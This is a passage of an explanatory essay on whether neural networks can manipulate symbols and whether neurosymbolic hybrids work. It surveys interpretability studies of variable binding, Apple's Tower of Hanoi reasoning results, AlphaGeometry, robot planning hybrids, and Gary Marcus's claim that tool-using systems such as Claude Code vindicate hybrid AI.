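The network still failed every item in SCAN's test of longer action sequences. In another benchmark, it failed every item of three types that used new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when the new problem as a whole resembles the practice problems, even if the particular items are new. The training distribution therefore still limits the network, but at the level of whole problems. The study is good evidence that a standard network can acquire systematic behavior, as Browning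 and LeCun predicted, but poor evidence about how children acquire it, because no child practises on 100,000 artificial grammars. Lake and Baroni don't claim otherwise.

### Reversing strings of any length

Length was also the main difficulty in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), a set of experiments by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind. The hierarchy, named after the linguist Noam Chomsky, sorts tasks by the kind of memory they need. A machine with a small fixed memory can tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Reversing a string of any length requires a stack, a pile of symbols from which the machine can remove only the top one. Writing a string out twice requires something like a tape that the machine can read and write at any point.

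Delétang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Plain recurrent networks handled the tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory and failed on the rest. Transformers failed even on some of the easiest tasks, such as deciding whether the number of 1s is even. Networks with a built-in stack or tape could solve many of the harder tasks. The other networks still failed with more data and longer training, although they fitted their training examples perfectly.

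Marcus cited this work in Noema as evidence that a system's built-in design largely determines how it generalizes. The work also weakens Browning and LeCun's argument that symbolic parts can't learn by backpropagation, because these stacks let the network add and remove symbols by degrees. A small change in a weight therefore makes a small change in the result.

The networks in the experiment were small, though, and each learned a single task from scratch. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) report in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that better ways of encoding a symbol's position, and meta-learning on suitable formal languages, have since substantially improved performance on long inputs. They add that people also struggle with some long inputs, such as sentences with many nested clauses. Linguists attribute this to limited memory and still credit people with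 knowing the rule, and the same reasoning may apply to some of the failures of networks.

### Three steps inside a language model

Since test scores can't settle whether a network manipulates symbols, several groups have looked inside transformers.

For each word or piece of a word, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Components called attention heads move information from one position to another. A head computes a "query" for the current position, and a "key" and a "value" for each position it can look at. It then copies mostly from the values whose keys best match the query.

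Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it the ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus had used with infants, but with arbitrary words. The model saw two complete examples and had to finish a third, which it did correctly 95 percent of the time. With syllables from the infant experiment, a problem might read "li na li, ga ti ga, wo fe ...". Yang and colleagues describe three steps:

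1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn words into variables. At the second "li", such a head finds the earlier "li" and copies information about its place in the example rather than its identity. The result is a code for "same as the first item", or A.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads work with these codes. At the end of the problem, they look back at the last item of each example, find A both times, and predict that A comes next.
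3. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the word that plays the part of A in the unfinished example, "wo", and the model writes it.

To test the first step, they compared examples like "li na li" and "na li li". Both end in "li", but "li" is A in the first and B in the second. They copied a head's output from a run on one pattern into a run on the other. This pushed the model towards the answer for the other pattern, which should not have happened if the head carried only the identity of the word. When they disabled the most important heads of any one type, the probability of the correct answer quickly dropped to zero. Disabling less important heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all of them were disabled.

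This is close to Marcus's test for whether a network implements a symbolic program. Yang and colleagues stated the three steps in advance and then looked for matching states inside the model, which makes it less likely that they read a program into the network afterwards. The match is imperfect because the codes for A and B kept some trace of the particular words. Most of the analyses also used only problems the model had solved, so they explain its successes better than its errors.

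### Learning to follow a chain of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, followed a transformer through its training to see how such a mechanism develops. The network had 37.8 million parameters and started with random weights. It read short programs and had to give the value of one variable. A simplified example is:

`k = 2`, `b = 7`, `j = k`, `w = j`, `#w:`

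The answer is 2, because w refers to j, j refers to k, and k is 2. The real programs had 17 lines and up to four such steps, along with irrelevant assignments like `b = 7`. Training went through three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | the answer is a number |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | rose to 56% | the answer is often the number on the first or second line |
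| 34,000 to 105,400 | rose to over 99.9% | how to follow the chain of variables |

To find out how the final network worked, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and copied parts of the resulting activity into a run on the original program. This showed that attention heads carried the number along the chain, from each line that assigned a variable to the next line that used it. The residual stream served as a memory with addresses, storing variable names and numbers in separate parts. Swapping only the part for numbers changed the answer as expected 92 percent of the time, and swapping only the part for names did so 87 percent of the time.

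The network kept its early guesswork. It mostly still took the shortcut when the answer was on the first line, and it used the chain-following mechanism when the shortcut would fail. No programmer would design variable binding this way. The combination worked on new programs of the same kind, but the programs in both training and testing had at most four steps, so the experiment did not test whether the network could follow a chain of ten.

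### Does the data or the design matter more?

Transformers might learn variables easily because attention is suited to the task. Li and Webb (2026) tested this idea in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They swapped a network's internal code for A with its code for B and measured how often this made the network follow the wrong rule. A high "flip rate" means the network relies on codes for the variables rather than on particular words.

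Variety in the training data made the biggest difference. With a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules, the flip rate was 5 percent when the network first became accurate. It rose to 95 percent with ten rules, and to nearly 100 percent with two rules and at least 500 words. Networks with small vocabularies also reached high flip rates if training continued long after they had become accurate.

Li and Webb removed, one at a time, features of the transformer that seemed useful for manipulating symbols, and the flip rate stayed at 90 percent or above. It reached 100 percent in a plain layered network without attention, though that network needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer.

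In another test, some words appeared only as A during training and others only as B, and Li and Webb then reversed these roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with a large vocabulary did well. Marcus claims that more experience of the same kind doesn't help a network use a familiar feature in a position where it has never occurred, but in this test it did.

Still, the plain network had some built-in structure. It represented a word by the same list of numbers wherever the word appeared, and it reused those lists to produce its answer. Marcus's even-number network lacked this sharing, and adding it was enough to solve that problem. Li and Webb's results suggest that a little shared structure and varied data can replace a built-in symbol system, at least for simple rules. They reproduced only the first of the three steps in Llama3-70B, and their networks applied the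 rule differently.

### Smolensky's equation in trained networks

Smolensky designed his 1990 structure for binding people to roles himself, rather than having a network learn it. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, looked for the same structure in networks that nobody had designed to have it.

They tried to reproduce a network's internal representations with the equation

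representation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f stands for an item, such as a word, and each r for its role, such as subject. The symbol ⊗ stands for Smolensky's binding by multiplication, and W and b stretch and shift the result to fit the network. After finding the values that fitted best, McCoy and colleagues replaced the network's representations with those from the equation. The network's behavior usually changed little, both in small networks that rearranged lists of letters and in seven large language models.

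They also edited the network's internal representation of a sentence. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they subtracted "clever" as the subject's adjective and added it back as the object's. The network then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Such edits worked about 90 percent of the time in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. They are strong evidence that the parts of Smolensky's patterns can have effects, which Fodor and McLaughlin had argued was impossible.

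McCoy and colleagues reject both the eliminative and the implementational view. They think networks come close to being symbol systems but fall short, since a true symbol system would have responded correctly to every edit. In a result that fits this idea well, a second network trained to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's representation of its final full stop was right 71 percent of the time. Given the equation's tidier version of that representation, it was right 96 percent of the time.

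The method is limited because the researchers had to guess the roles in advance and chose tasks that a simple symbolic program could do perfectly. The finding also doesn't explain why networks with such orderly representations so often fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly representations only for combinations in its training data.

These studies count against Marcus's view that the machinery for symbols must be innate, at least for machines. He can reply that the training data helped the networks. Griffiths and colleagues point out that this data usually comes from symbolic systems, whether people writing sentences and code or a program generating examples. Language models also train on trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps 10 to 100 million, and models trained on only that much are far less capable. People may therefore need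 innate structure that a machine with more data can do without.

### The Tower of Hanoi

A network can have a symbolic mechanism and still not use it reliably. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested "reasoning" models on four puzzles that could be made harder in gradual steps. These models write out their working before they answer. The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks take 127 and eight take 255. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying people across a river.

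Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on moderately hard puzzles, but on the hardest ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. Claude with reasoning solved most Tower of Hanoi puzzles with seven disks but almost none with eight. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

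Marcus called the paper "a knockout blow for LLMs" and concluded that they can't replace conventional algorithms. He warned that a model's success with four disks can mislead users into thinking it has found a general solution.

The most widely shared rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as its first author. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, later explained that he had written it with the model as a joke and that it contained mathematical errors. Two of its objections still deserve an answer.

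The first was that models ran out of space to write down all the moves. This is true for the largest puzzles, but it doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks. If a move takes ten tokens (pieces of text), the 255 moves needed for eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000. The list of moves alone would exceed that limit only with thirteen or more disks.

The second objection, that some of the river puzzles had no solution, was correct. With six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, nobody can get everyone across, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. But Claude had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in eleven moves.

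One wrong move spoils the whole answer, so longer solutions are more likely to fail, but accumulating errors don't account for such a sudden collapse. Eight disks take about twice as many moves as seven, so if every move carried the same risk of error, a model that solved 80 percent of the seven-disk puzzles should solve about 64 percent of the eight-disk ones. Some models declined to write out long solutions, so they failed to complete the task, but not necessarily because they didn't understand it.

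Marcus conceded that many people would also make mistakes with eight disks, but said that this is why people invented computers. Others pointed out that the models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. Marcus counted this as a win for neurosymbolic AI, because the program is symbolic. He has a point, since the program carries out the moves, but the model had to understand the general method to write it. To support Apple's result, he also cites a 2026 robot study in which models related to LLMs failed on a larger version of the puzzle.

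The models Apple tested are now old. The long computer-checked proofs of 2026 required AI systems to keep far more steps in order than an eight-disk puzzle does, though a proof checker can catch mistakes along the way. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant had already reported an error-free solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave a language model the method, asked it for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several answers. An ordinary program counted the votes and passed the position of the disks from one step to the next, whereas the models in Apple's test had to keep track of the whole solution themselves.

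## What would a hybrid system look like, and which have worked?

The error-free solution for 20 disks paired a language model with an ordinary program, but Marcus wants a much deeper combination. In *The Next Decade in AI*, he proposes a four-part research programme: hybrid architecture, large-scale knowledge, reasoning and cognitive models.

A hybrid architecture is meant to combine learning from data with rules that hold for every case. Marcus could point to working examples in 2020. Google Search used neural networks alongside the Knowledge Graph, a symbolic database of facts. OpenAI had built a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. A conventional algorithm chose the turns, and a neural network controlled the fingers. But Marcus doesn't specify a design. He compares his advice to saying that a web browser needs a general-purpose programming language, which is true but only a start.

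The second part, large-scale knowledge, is meant to fix the patchy knowledge that networks pick up from text. GPT-2 once continued a sentence about breaking a glass bottle of water with the claim that the water would "probably roll". Marcus wants systems to have a store of general statements, many of them about causes. They would learn most of these but start with basic frameworks for time, space and causality. His most detailed example is a set of logical axioms about containers, which he wrote with Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue. One axiom is that two objects cannot overlap in space, and another is that a closed container completely surrounds a cavity. From such axioms a robot could work out that water in a kettle with its lid on can only leave through the spout, even if it had never seen that kind of kettle. Marcus knew of no system that could learn axioms like these.

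With reasoning, a system shouldn't have to memorize every fact separately. If it stores the rule that all humans are mortal, it can infer that Plato and Aristotle are mortal. Marcus says little about how to build this part. He thinks reasoning might "sort itself out" once the first two parts exist, or might need major advances of its own.

A cognitive model is a running record of a particular situation, with the people and things in it, their properties, and what happened when. Suppose a child is alone at noon with a closed jar that contains a cookie, and at 12:05 the jar is closed and the cookie is gone. The child must have opened the jar and taken the cookie before eating it, but may have closed the jar before or after eating. When the chatbot Meena named the same band as its favorite and its least favorite, Marcus blamed the lack of such a record. He describes clearly what a cognitive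 model should contain, but says nobody can yet derive rich ones automatically from text or video.

In 2020 Marcus wrote that expecting reasoning and cognitive models to emerge from more training data was "like waiting for a miracle". Today's language models can answer questions like the one about the cookie, so the case for his programme now depends on whether it would make systems more reliable.

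### What Cyc achieved

The largest attempt to write down common sense by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984. It has taken thousands of person-years and now holds more than 25 million axioms. In an example from Scientific American, if Cyc has axioms stating that daughters are children, parents love their children, and people smile when they see a loved one, it can infer that a mother will smile when she sees her daughter.

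Marcus considers Cyc's analysis of *Romeo and Juliet* the best case for this kind of reasoning. Cyc used a record of what each character did, knew and intended at each point in the story. It combined this with general knowledge, such as the fact that a dead person doesn't have to marry anyone, to draw conclusions about the characters' plans. Marcus judged these inferences far beyond anything deep learning had produced by 2020, and far easier for people to check.

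However, Cyc's staff had translated the story into logic by hand. Cyc couldn't read the play or even a plot summary, and few practical problems come already written in logic. Marcus concedes that the commercial results were modest and that most people who know of Cyc regard it as a failure.

In 2023 Marcus and Lenat tried using a language model as the translator, asking GPT-3 to put a question into Cyc's language. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. GPT-3's output looked right at first, but it implied that the date was touching the object. GPT-3 is now an old model, so this failure doesn't rule out the approach.

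Better translation wouldn't solve the problem of exceptions, such as parents who don't love their children. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, thinks symbols help a system apply knowledge to new situations but should be used only where they are useful. She calls Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea".

### Kautz's six designs

The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neurosymbolic systems into six types in a 2020 lecture. The example for the last type is more recent than his lecture.

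| Design | Example |
|---|---|
| A network takes in symbols and puts out symbols | A language model such as GPT-2 |
| A symbolic program calls on a network | AlphaGo |
| A network turns raw input into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons about them | The neuro-symbolic concept learner, which answers questions about pictures |
| Symbolic knowledge enters a network through its training examples | Guillaume Lample and François Charton's network for solving integrals |
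| Logical rules shape a network's structure or the error it learns to reduce | Logic tensor networks |
| A network calls on a symbolic reasoner | Program-Aided Language models, which write Python code for a computer to run |

The first type is controversial because it includes every language model. If language models count as hybrids, Marcus's claim that robust AI needs a hybrid has almost no content. d'Avila Garcez (2025), who has worked on neurosymbolic systems for more than twenty years, argues in *Neurosymbolic AI* that having symbols as input and output doesn't make a language model neurosymbolic.

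Kautz's list also doesn't tell an engineer which design to choose. In *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI* (Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), the report of a seminar of 34 specialists, three participants rate his classification as descriptive but neither predictive nor prescriptive. They found that even the definition of a neurosymbolic system was still in dispute.

### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

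AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind program for olympiad geometry problems, shows what each half of a hybrid can contribute. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop between a language model and a symbolic deduction engine. The engine applies geometric rules to the known facts until it proves the theorem or runs out of new conclusions. It also does algebra with angles, ratios and distances. But it can't add points to the diagram, which many proofs require.

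Take a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal.

1. The engine derives everything it can from AB = AC, but doesn't reach the goal.
2. The language model reads the problem and proposes a construction: "D as the midpoint of BC".
3. The engine now has new facts. BD equals DC, and D lies on the line BC.
4. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, because AB = AC, BD = DC and they share AD. Their angles at B and C are therefore equal, which completes the proof.

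On harder problems, the loop continues until the engine finds a proof or reaches a limit. One olympiad problem from 2015 needed three extra points. A bad suggestion can waste time, but it can't lead the engine to prove a false theorem as long as the engine's rules are sound.

Trinh and colleagues trained the language model without human proofs. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and had the engine derive what followed. For each conclusion, a program traced which facts the proof had used. Some proofs relied on points that weren't needed to state the theorem. The program moved these points out of the problem and into the proof, so that the language model would learn to supply them. This produced about 100 million different theorems with proofs, of which about 9 million contained such extra points. The model trained first on the whole collection and then again on those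 9 million.

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO):

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic technique and the previous best | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with constructions from human-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
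| AlphaGeometry without the first round of training | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without the second round of training | 23 |

The engine solved 14 problems by itself, and the trained language model added 11. With only a fifth of the training data, AlphaGeometry still solved 21. The comparison is weaker evidence about purely neural systems, because GPT-4 had no special training in geometry, and Trinh and colleagues don't report how well their own language model would have written whole proofs without the engine.

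### Geometry without a neural network

A later experiment makes the neural half look less important. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, HAGeo, with no neural network. HAGeo solved 25 of the 30 problems when it added points at random, and 28 when it also looked for promising points, such as the intersection of three lines or a midpoint on an existing circle. Duan and colleagues also report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs was wrong, which reduces its score to 24.

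HAGeo's deduction engine was more than twenty times as fast as AlphaGeometry's, averaging 1.75 seconds per problem instead of 42.77, so it could try many more constructions in the same time. Its results show that, for these problems, a faster symbolic engine and a simple search can replace the language model that DeepMind trained on 100 million proofs. The language model may still have helped AlphaGeometry, whose slower engine needed better suggestions.

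DeepMind improved both the neural and symbolic halves in AlphaGeometry2. Chervonyi and colleagues report in *Gold-Medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that it solved 84 percent of all IMO geometry problems from the last 25 years, compared with 54 percent for the original. It also solved all 30 problems on the shorter test. The review *AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits both AlphaGeometry2 and HAGeo with gold-medal performance. The 30-problem test is too small and too easy to separate the two systems well, which is partly why Duan and colleagues built a harder set of 409 problems.

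Geometry is unusually favorable to hybrids because it has exact rules and a program can generate unlimited correct examples. Trinh and colleagues also had to leave out the quarter of eligible IMO geometry problems that their formal language could not express.

### Questions about pictures

The neuro-symbolic concept learner, which Jiayuan Mao and colleagues presented in 2019, works with images as well as rules. One network finds the objects in a picture and estimates their properties. Another turns a question about the picture into a short program. For "Is there a rubber object behind the green cube?", the program would find the green cube, select everything behind it, keep only the rubber objects, and check whether any remain. Because the steps are separate, the system can reuse "behind" and "rubber" in new combinations.

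The system learns from pictures paired with questions and answers what words such as "rubber" refer to, so nobody has to label the objects.

Mao's figure of 92 percent accuracy with 1 percent of the usual training data comes from a system of this design. The figure would be more informative if she had also given *Nature* the score of a neural system trained on the same small sample. *Scientific American* reports that a similar hybrid of hers did much better than a neural system at guiding a robot that met unfamiliar objects while washing dishes or making tea.

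### A robot plays the Tower of Hanoi

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) compared a hybrid system with a neural network, π0, on the Tower of Hanoi, using a simulated robot arm and blocks instead of disks. π0 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They further trained one version of π0 to respond to the single command "Play Towers of Hanoi". A second version received the correct next step from outside the model, such as "Pick the blue block".

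In the hybrid, one network locates the blocks, a symbolic planner works out the sequence of moves, and smaller networks carry out each move.

| | π0, one command | π0, given the correct steps | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a single block | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three-block puzzle | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four-block puzzle | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Training time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 34 minutes |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |
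| Energy per three-block game (kilojoules) | 7.96 | 6.94 | 0.83 |

The hybrid used about an eightieth of the training energy and about a tenth of the energy per game. It learned from 50 demonstrations of moving a block, none of which showed a complete game, while π0 learned from 300 recordings, half of them complete three-block games. Marcus summed up the lesson as "Different tools for different jobs" and took the study as support for hybrids.

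The planner gave the hybrid an advantage, although it wasn't built for this puzzle. It was MetricFF, a standard program that can plan in any domain whose rules it receives. Another program inferred the rules from the demonstrations, so nobody wrote them by hand. But people had labelled the steps in those demonstrations, and the data showed which steps could follow which, whereas π0 had to infer the rules from video and movements. At test time, the user also gave the planner the start and the goal. The biggest advantage was that the Tower of Hanoi has exact rules and few possible positions, which is the kind of problem that symbolic planners handle best.

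The gap on three blocks, however, seems to come mostly from skill at moving blocks rather than from the planner. Duggan and colleagues found that π0 failed mostly because it couldn't grasp or place blocks accurately, and even the version given perfect plans never finished a game. A three-block game takes seven moves. If each move succeeds 87 percent of the time, independently of the others, a robot will complete all seven in about 38 percent of games, close to π0's 34 percent. At 99 percent per move, it will complete them in about 93 percent, close to the hybrid's 95. This estimate is rough, since π0's failures clustered early in the game.

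The four-block puzzle is better evidence for Marcus. It takes fifteen moves, so by the same calculation π0 should have won about 12 percent of games, but it won none. Both versions had learned the three-block routine and could not adapt it. The correct first move was to put the top block in the middle, but they usually tried to put it on the right, as in the three-block game, even when instructed otherwise.

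The study has other limits. It took place entirely in simulation. Duggan and colleagues kept a default setting in π0's training software that was meant for a different kind of data, although they report that switching it off didn't change the overall pattern. π0 is also a general-purpose model that can learn many tasks, whereas they trained their hybrid only to stack blocks. When they asked GPT-5, a language model from 2025, to plan the moves, it gave a perfect plan 84 percent of the time, so it could do much of the planner's job, though less reliably.

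Other robot experiments suggest that neither side's scores are fixed. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that leads to success, to raise a vision-language-action model's success rate on a different set of long tasks from 17.3 to 97.6 percent. In *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a robot guided by general-purpose AI models completed the Tower of Hanoi in several trials. That system kept an explicit map of the objects and their relations, so its success isn't clear evidence for pure networks.

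Hybrids have also done well on less artificial tasks. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a hybrid in which a vision-language model gathers the facts relevant to a household chore and a symbolic search finds the steps. It succeeded on 90 to 99 percent of tasks in two simulated homes. *SkipVLA* (2026) reports that, on real robots, adding classical planning to two neural models cut the energy per successful trial by 52.4 and 29.1 percent. These savings are far smaller than the tenfold difference in Duggan and colleagues' simulation, probably because the robots still ran a large neural model for part of each task.

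### Can a machine find its own symbols?

Critics usually cite Cyc as evidence that hand-made symbols don't scale. Duggan and colleagues' hybrid is a partial answer because it inferred its rules from 50 demonstrations, but those rules covered only one small world of blocks.

d'Avila Garcez proposes a more general method, which he calls the neurosymbolic cycle. A network learns a little from data, and a program extracts rules from it. People or programs then reason about those rules and correct them. The corrected rules go back into a smaller network, which trains on more data, and the cycle repeats. Scaling then means going round the cycle more often instead of building a larger network.

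Suppose a network has learned to judge which of two towers of blocks is taller. A program might extract the rule that if one tower is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, the first is also taller than the third. With "greater" in place of "taller", the same rule holds for handwritten digits, although nothing in a picture of a 7 shows that it is greater than a 3. The system could therefore reuse the rule when learning to compare digits and need fewer examples. The rule also applies to any number of towers, not just those in the training data.

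D'Avila Garcez describes such reasoning as "correct by design", but this is true only of the steps from the rules to the conclusions. If a rule misdescribes the network, or the network has learned something false, correct reasoning will produce false conclusions. Researchers therefore measure an extracted rule's fidelity, or how closely it matches the network's behavior. D'Avila Garcez concedes that extraction is the main bottleneck, that it may be impossible for networks as large as language models, and that the leading AI companies haven't adopted the approach. He suggests extracting rules from small parts of a network while it is still training.

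Researchers also lack clear criteria for when a system should invent a new symbol, which Hitzler and colleagues list among the field's open problems. A program that sorts fruit may need only "apple", while one that runs a grocery may need to distinguish Fuji from Honeycrisp.

### Putting logic into the error

Browning and LeCun objected that backpropagation can't pass through a symbolic module, because a small change in the module's input often doesn't change its output. In *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020), d'Avila Garcez and Lamb answer this objection with logic tensor networks, which let a statement be partly true by representing truth as a number between 0 and 1. A broken rule adds to the error that training reduces.

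Take the rule "if something is a cat, it is an animal", and suppose a network rates a picture 0.9 for "cat" and 0.6 for "animal". In one common version of this logic, the truth of the rule is

1 − 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.7

so the rule adds 0.3 to the error. Raising "animal" to 0.61 raises the truth of the rule to 0.71, and backpropagation can use that small improvement to adjust the weights.

This solves the gradient problem but gives up the guarantee that makes symbols attractive. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar that Hitzler and colleagues organized discussed a self-driving car that must never break a safety rule. Putting the rule into the training error makes violations less likely. A separate symbolic check on the car's final decision can rule them out, if the car perceives the situation correctly.

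Training both halves together is also hard in practice. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2025) say in *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* that problems with scale and training have confined such methods to simple tasks, while purely neural models have advanced. AlphaGeometry and the robot hybrid avoided this difficulty because their networks were trained separately from the symbolic component. Their success shows that networks and symbolic modules can work together, though not that they are easy to train as one system.

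### No all-purpose design

Each successful hybrid divides the work in a way that someone designed for one kind of task. AlphaGeometry's engine can't plan a robot's movements, and the robot's planner can't answer questions about a picture. William Regli, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told *Nature* that combining the two traditions means designing a "two-headed beast". His colleague Brandon Colelough thinks the missing piece is a "conductor" that decides when to use which method. In his view, AlphaGeometry does this well within its narrow field, and a conductor that worked in any field would be AGI.

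Marcus doesn't claim to have an all-purpose design. He calls hybrids necessary but not sufficient for robust intelligence, and argues that researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible because most of the money and effort went into deep learning. When critics say that hybrids have a poor record, he replies that people had also dismissed deep learning in the early 2000s, shortly before it succeeded. The comparison shows that a poor record can mislead, but many ideas with poor records never succeed. His complaint about neglect was more justified in 2020 than it is now, because research on neurosymbolic AI has grown rapidly since about 2021.

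## Do today's tool-using AI systems prove Marcus right?

Marcus used to take most of his examples of successful hybrids from research laboratories. Since 2025 he has argued that the AI companies' flagship products are hybrids too, whatever the companies call them, and that they work for the reasons he gave long ago.

He made this case in July 2025 in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 are language models that can use a code interpreter. The model writes a short Python program, an ordinary computer runs it, and the model reads the result before continuing. Both models scored higher on hard tests with tools than without them.

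A tool might help a model multiply numbers correctly. A model that predicts the product of 4,817 and 6,392 as text may get a digit wrong. If it writes `print(4817 * 6392)` instead, the computer returns 30,790,264, using a procedure that works for any two numbers. That procedure is an operation over variables in the sense Marcus has used since the 1990s.

### The file at the center of Claude Code

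His other main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Programmers call the ordinary code around a language model its harness. Claude Code's harness runs roughly this loop:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, the conversation so far and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command.
2. The model writes a reply, which may ask for a tool, for example to run the project's tests.
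3. The harness checks whether the user allows this, runs the command and adds the output to the conversation.
4. The model reads the output and decides what to do next. The loop ends when the model stops asking for tools.

The source code of this harness leaked on 31 March 2026. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally bundled an internal debugging file into a routine update. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus reported that the program had at its center a 3,167-line "kernel" called print.ts. He wrote that much of it is a huge IF-THEN conditional, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, that McCarthy, Minsky and Simon would have recognised instantly. He concluded that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

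Engineers found the same numbers but drew a different lesson. *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) lists the 12 levels and roughly 486 branch points among its findings on code structure, next to 64,464 lines without automated tests and a single screen component of 5,005 lines. A branch point is a place where a program can go more than one way, and programmers count them to estimate how hard code will be to test. A high count is a sign of tangled code rather than sophisticated reasoning, and Marcus himself calls the symbolic part "a mess". The 3,167 lines are one function inside a longer file, and most programmers would have split that function up.

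*Claude Code Exposed* (2026) places the loop between the model and its tools in query.ts, a file of 1,729 lines, so print.ts doesn't seem to be the center of Claude Code either.

How the work is divided between symbolic code and the neural network matters more than which file contains the loop. In the robot hybrid that played the Tower of Hanoi, a symbolic planner chose the sequence of moves. In Claude Code, the model chooses each action, and the harness carries it out, blocks it or prompts the user. Most of the harness's IF-THEN rules concern matters such as permissions, errors and the display, whereas the rules in a classic symbolic program contained knowledge of its subject, such as which symptoms point to which disease.

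Marcus still has a point about the loop itself. A model that couldn't run the tests would have to guess whether its code worked.

### What does "hybrid" rule out?

Even a plain chatbot depends on ordinary code to split the text into pieces, select the numbers the processor multiplies and check the user's password. If any such code makes a system neurosymbolic, then the perceptron that Rosenblatt simulated on an IBM computer in 1958 and every network since are hybrids, and the claim that robust AI needs a hybrid could never be wrong.

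One reasonable definition of a hybrid system would require the symbolic part to do some of the task that the network would otherwise have to do. A code interpreter qualifies, because without it the network would have to do the multiplication, but a password check doesn't. A stricter definition would require the symbolic part to contain knowledge of the subject or to decide on some of the steps. AlphaGeometry's deduction engine meets this definition too, but a Python interpreter doesn't, because it only runs the program the model writes.

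Marcus uses something like the looser definition. He counts OpenAI's Code Interpreter as hybrid AI because, when a model calls code, "you are asking symbolic AI to do an important part of the work".

Critics answer that the neural network does the interesting part, because it selects a useful calculation, writes the program and detects results that make no sense. OpenAI also trained o3 by reinforcement learning to use tools when they would help. On this view, the system is a network that has learned to use a computer as people do, and that no more makes it a hybrid than using a spreadsheet makes an accountant one.

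Marcus can reply, as he did to Browning and LeCun, that a learned hybrid is still a hybrid. He could add that the model didn't learn the interpreter. Programmers built Python, with its variables and bindings, and connected it to the model, so the interpreter is much closer to built-in structure than to something learned from a blank start. But to write a correct program, the model must already keep track of which variable holds which value, so the interpreter can't be the only part of the system that handles variables.

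Tool use also weakens LeCun's view, reported by Scientific American, that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with neural-network learning. o3 learned to use Python through reinforcement learning, which only has to strengthen whatever led to a right answer.

### Has Marcus changed his claim?

Some critics think Marcus has quietly replaced a strong claim with a weak one. They argue that he used to call LLMs the wrong approach and now takes credit when an LLM with a few tools succeeds. In an online discussion of his essay, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter wrote "Looks like a surrender to me". The commenter added that if a Python interpreter counts as a win for Marcus, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022.

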